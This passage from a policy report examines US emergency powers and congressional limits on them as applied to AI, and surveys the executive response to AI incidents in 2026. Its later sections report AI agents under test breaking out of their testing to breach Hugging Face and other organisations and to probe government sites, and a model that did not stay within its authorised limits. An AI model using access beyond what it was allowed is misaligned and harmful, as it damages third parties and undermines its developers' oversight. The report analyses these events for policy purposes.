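The House resolution on Canada went to a Senate committee the next day and was still there in June, according to CongressDocket's *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*. The House vote was also 68 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

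*National Emergencies Act* (Greene, 2025) counts 16 resolutions to end emergencies up to February 2025. One became law, ending the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden planned to end it himself.

Members who vote for a bill may still refuse to override a veto of it. In January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's vetoes of two infrastructure bills that Congress had passed unanimously (KSL, *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes*). An emergency declared after a real AI disaster would probably have more support than the tariffs did, at least at first, so Congress would be even less likely to end it early.

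### Bills that would make emergencies lapse

The main reform proposal would reverse this procedure by requiring a majority in Congress to keep an emergency in force, rather than two-thirds to end it. H.R. 3908, introduced in Congress in 2025, would end each new emergency after 20 days on which the chambers meet, unless Congress passed a law approving it. According to Congress.wiki, an approved emergency would last a year before Congress had to approve it again. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, has a similar bill, the *Article One Act* (Office of Rep. Roy, 2026).

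The idea has had support from both parties. In 2019 a Senate committee approved a version by Republican Mike Lee with the backing of 12 of its 14 members, according to The Fulcrum. The full Senate never passed it.

Twenty meeting days can take much longer than 20 calendar days. If the president declared an emergency just as Congress left for a five-week summer break, and the chambers then met four days a week, the emergency would last ten weeks without approval. That is plenty of time to freeze an attacker's assets or restore a hospital network. The proposal would matter more for an emergency that a president wanted to keep for years.

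A time limit on emergencies would not affect many of the powers in this report. Rated orders and export licences don't require a declaration, so they would continue after an emergency lapsed. Lee's 2019 bill exempted emergencies that relied only on IEEPA, and a reform with that exemption would limit domestic emergency powers but leave sanctions almost untouched. The Cato Institute would include those emergencies but give them 90 days.

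### What Democrats could do from January 2027

According to *This Is Not The End Of It* (Morgan, 2026), Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, with 56 Senate seats and at least 257 House seats. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 33 Republican representatives.

In October, House Democrats were already writing bills to limit emergency powers, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Making Plans to Clean Up Government* (2026). Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urges Congress to use the opportunity. Trump, who has promised to become "Mr. Veto" (Ynet, *I'll become Mr. Veto*), would very probably veto such a bill.

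Democrats have more leverage over laws that the president needs. The DPA expires on 11 December 2026, and if Congress renews it only briefly, the new majorities could demand limits on its use against AI developers in return for the next renewal. Trump could not use his veto to keep the Act from expiring. But letting it lapse would be a crude threat, because that would also stop new rated orders for hospitals.

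Congress can also forbid agencies to spend money on a particular activity. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains how a "no funds" rider on a spending bill could restrict the war with Iran. A similar rider could bar the Commerce Department from enforcing licence requirements on ordinary domestic use of an AI model. The bill would still need 60 Senate votes and the president's signature, but the president could reject the rider only by vetoing the whole bill and risking a shutdown.

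Congressional committees could subpoena officials and the developer for the evidence behind an emergency order without needing the president's signature. Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, admits that Trump's Justice Department is unlikely to punish people who refuse, but says the House can sue them, according to CBS News' *What Trump's final 2 years in office will look like*. Such suits are slow. Donald McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel, received a House subpoena in April 2019 but did not testify until June 2021.

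The House might also try to challenge an order in court. Gregory Meeks, who will chair its Foreign Affairs Committee, is considering lawsuits to enforce votes on war powers, according to Lynch in *Democrats plan high-stakes showdown with Trump over war powers*. It is uncertain whether courts would hear them. In 2020 an appeals court let the House sue over money spent on the border wall, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the dispute had ended.

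### Whether the right to sue favours foreign punishment

A US developer can use every argument described above and can afford to make them, but a foreign company has fewer available. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution, although a foreign company with property or a substantial presence in the country can usually claim a right to a fair process. A sanctioned company can hire American lawyers, but it needs a Treasury licence to pay them from its frozen funds.

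Foreign companies sometimes win court challenges to US restrictions. In January 2021 the Pentagon labelled the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi a military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. A federal judge suspended the label in March because the evidence for it, which included a Chinese state award to Xiaomi's founder, was weak. Xiaomi sued under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company on Commerce's export blacklist could not bring the same claim, because the Act does not cover challenges to that list.

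Americans harmed by a measure against foreigners can also sue, as WeChat users, TikTok creators and importers did. In the foreign-attack case, freezing the assets of the laboratory that received the stolen weights would hurt few Americans, so there might be no American plaintiff. But a ban on a popular foreign model would hurt thousands of American businesses, and some would sue.

Foreign companies' weaker rights to sue make them easier for a president to punish than American ones, but the difference in statutory authority probably matters more. IEEPA clearly authorises freezing foreign attackers' assets, and the attackers would probably lose in court even with a US company's full rights, whereas no statute clearly authorises an order to stop a domestic training run. The difference in rights to sue matters more when officials are unsure who caused an AI disaster. A president who wrongly blamed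 a foreign company would face a weaker legal challenge than one who wrongly blamed an American developer, which gives him some reason to prefer the foreign explanation.

Presidents do declare emergencies over domestic problems, however. Notice & Comment counts 13 in the past five years that were at least partly domestic, compared with almost none before 2010. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a president only if the developer is willing to sue. After the order against Fable 5, Anthropic negotiated with the government, and a small customer went to court. A developer that depends on federal contracts, chip licences and the president's goodwill may prefer a quick settlement to a favourable ruling a year later.

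## What the executive branch did after the AI incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI agents under test at two US developers got into or probed other organisations' computer systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government sites. There are no known deaths or injuries.

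These incidents resemble the domestic-accident case, except that they did not involve hospitals. The administration responded with voluntary agreements and new committees, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran an inquiry into the industry. None of the responses made public by early December used an emergency power against a developer or a foreign actor. The Commerce Department could have sent a developer an unpublished letter, but there is no public evidence of one.

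The government acted against foreign companies in these months, but for reasons other than the AI incidents. The October sanctions were over alleged theft of trade secrets, and the August emergency was over grid equipment. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

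| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal basis | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Order on testing before release | The president's general authority | No |
| August | Testing framework under that order | The June order | No |
| 25 September | Incident channel and AI talks with China | The president's conduct of foreign relations | No |
| 29 September | White House accord | None needed for a voluntary agreement | No |
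| 30 September | FTC inquiry confirmed | The FTC's ordinary powers | Yes, if it issues formal demands |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | The president's authority over his officials | No |
| 13 October | Justice Department task force | The Attorney General's authority over the department | No new duties, but existing criminal law applies |

### The June testing order

President Trump signed the testing order before the incidents began, more than five weeks ahead of the attack on Hugging Face. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cites the Constitution and "the laws of the United States" but no specific statute. He did not need one, because he was instructing his own agencies and inviting companies to cooperate.

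The order gave a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Because the tests are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify.

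Section 3(c) of the testing order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. That limit applies only to the order, which left export-control law unchanged. Ten days after the order, Commerce used that law to restrict Fable 5. Anthropic might reasonably have seen little difference between the restriction and the mandatory permit the president had just ruled out.

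The order would probably not have prevented the July attack even if OpenAI had followed it perfectly, because it lets the government look at a model before release, whereas the agents broke out during the company's own testing.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August, and the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so companies that hadn't seen it could not easily volunteer to follow it.

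The independence of federal AI safety work is also in some doubt. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). A White House that wants models released quickly might not welcome a bad test result.

The June order's criminal provisions have more legal force. The president told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including through AI agents. But the main federal hacking law generally requires intentional access without authorisation, so a developer whose agents escaped from a test could argue that it did not intend the access. Ropes & Gray also notes that the Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021.

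### The accord and the new task forces

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the four commitments in the one-page accord. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The controls are meant to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, as happened that summer. The accord sets no penalty for breaking a promise, and says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense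 "over time".

The accord could still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A hospital suing a developer after an accident could argue that the developer had failed to do what its industry considered normal. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Nothing suggests that the accord went through the section 708 procedure, which could have given the signatories an antitrust defence.

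The FTC inquiry is the only measure in the table that could force developers to hand over evidence. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack may not have prompted it. The FTC can demand documents and bring cases over unfair or deceptive business practices even when there is no emergency. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now has the job of both investigating these companies and helping them stay ahead, because he is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which the president created on 4 October to maintain the country's lead in AI.

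Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force, which has 120 days to report. If the period began on the day of the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The Force will review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to a Wall Street Journal account of its charter relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Officials told the Journal that industry would still primarily manage the risks. So nearly three months after the attack on Hugging Face, the administration was still working out what it could do under its existing powers.

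The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October and announced the task force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it coordinates criminal and civil cases and focuses on misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that break the law. The foreign-attack case fits that list well, but an accident in a developer's own test fits only if the developer broke a law.

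On 25 September, the US announced that its talks with China had produced a broader dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither binds developers. Soon afterwards, NDTV Profit's *Trump Names US Intelligence Chief Clayton As AI Czar* reported that Trump did not intend to cooperate with President Xi on governing AI, which makes the channel the more useful of the two. After an attack on the power grid, the president could use it to ask Beijing about the source before signing a foreign-threat finding, though Beijing would deny involvement if it were responsible.

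### The developers' own pauses

The developers stopped more work than the government did. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its paper *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

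Anthropic later postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give the company time to better protect the model's weights and improve the training that makes the model behave as intended, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. No law required any of these pauses, and each company could decide when to resume.

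In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter rules, citing their own pauses (Grande 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

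Amodei's November proposals would give the government much of the authority it lacks under existing law. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run compulsory tests, and companies would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, which is where the 2026 incidents began. Training or use of a model could be blocked if its abilities passed set limits without matching safeguards. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of only 14 days, much shorter than the one it wants the law to require of everyone. The difference is understandable because Anthropic has rivals, and competition tends to keep voluntary pauses short.

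### "Brakes" and the lead over China

Trump responded that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press and CBS News reported in late September. He told industry executives on 29 September, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead" (The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the people at the labs "have to accept responsibility".

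Clayton has also rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would keep going. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he says that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI. Those laws could make a developer compensate a hospital for an outage, possibly years later, but they would do little on the day the hospital's systems went down.

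Amodei accepts that the lead over China matters but draws the opposite conclusion. He wants the government to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, so that US companies can develop their models more carefully without losing that lead. The president could do much of this with export controls.

### Critics in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders said in June that the testing order was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Once Democrats control Congress in January, they plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

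House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. The caucus has no power to issue orders, but when an AI system fails or is compromised, it intends to use its contacts in industry and government to work out the cause and advise Congress.

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced. It would require risk management and independent evaluation of frontier models. As first written, it would have barred states from imposing their own requirements for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), but Obernolte has not yet agreed to it. Other bipartisan bills would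 create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, as Tam notes in *United States*, but none has become law.

### Why the administration held back

No known order followed the July attack, even though it was a real break-in. The lack of casualties must have reduced the pressure to act, but nobody had died in June either, when Commerce took Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak. One difference is that OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents and moved to contain them, whereas officials claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix its model. By the time a government order could have reached OpenAI, the company had already paused some of the work the order might have stopped.

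Rivalry with China is the explanation with the most direct evidence. In May, before any of these incidents, Trump cited it when he withdrew an earlier draft of the testing order, saying he did not want a "blocker" on the US lead. His officials were still citing it in October. But his administration has been less careful about that lead elsewhere. By 11 May, according to licensing records, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. The rivalry also explains only why Trump would avoid slowing developers down, not why he didn't order better protection for model weights, which it gave him a reason to do.

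The May episode is also the best evidence of industry influence. Lennett describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks after the White House had invited executives to the signing. The draft would have let the government see models up to 90 days before their release to trusted partners, and the final order cut that to 30. But by the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for stricter rules, and the president refused. If industry influence decided the matter, it came from people who opposed regulation, as the president already did.

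Doubtful legal authority is the weakest explanation for why the administration didn't do more. A cautious lawyer would have warned the president against trying to halt a training run, but this administration has often acted on doubtful authority, as it did with the tariffs and Fable 5. It could also have subpoenaed OpenAI's test records under section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which would have been fairly safe legally.

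The most likely explanation is that Trump had decided before July not to restrain developers, and the incidents did not hurt enough people to change his mind. The companies' own pauses made it easier for him to leave the matter to them. This is an inference from public statements and timing, because no record of the administration's internal discussions about emergency powers has become public.

### How far 2026 predicts a larger crisis

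The 2026 incidents are a reasonable guide to what this administration does when it has a choice, but they don't reliably predict what it would do if hospitals were down and patients were dying. Trump has changed course under that kind of pressure before. For more than a week in March 2020, he resisted calls to compel companies to make medical supplies, then he acted against General Motors.

The incidents also involved two developers that investigated themselves and published what they found. If a company denied responsibility or had lost control of its own systems, the government would have to choose between compulsion and waiting. The voluntary measures of 2026 would be of little use then, because they all depend on the company's cooperation.

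AI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For a week, a domestic accident could have been mistaken for a foreign attack. If the target had been a hospital network, the president would have been under pressure that week to name a culprit.

The decision not to use emergency powers also left them untested. A subpoena for OpenAI's records in August, when the stakes were fairly low, would have shown how quickly officials could draft one, whether the company would comply, and how a judge would view this use of the DPA. Officials will now have to learn those things during a worse incident.
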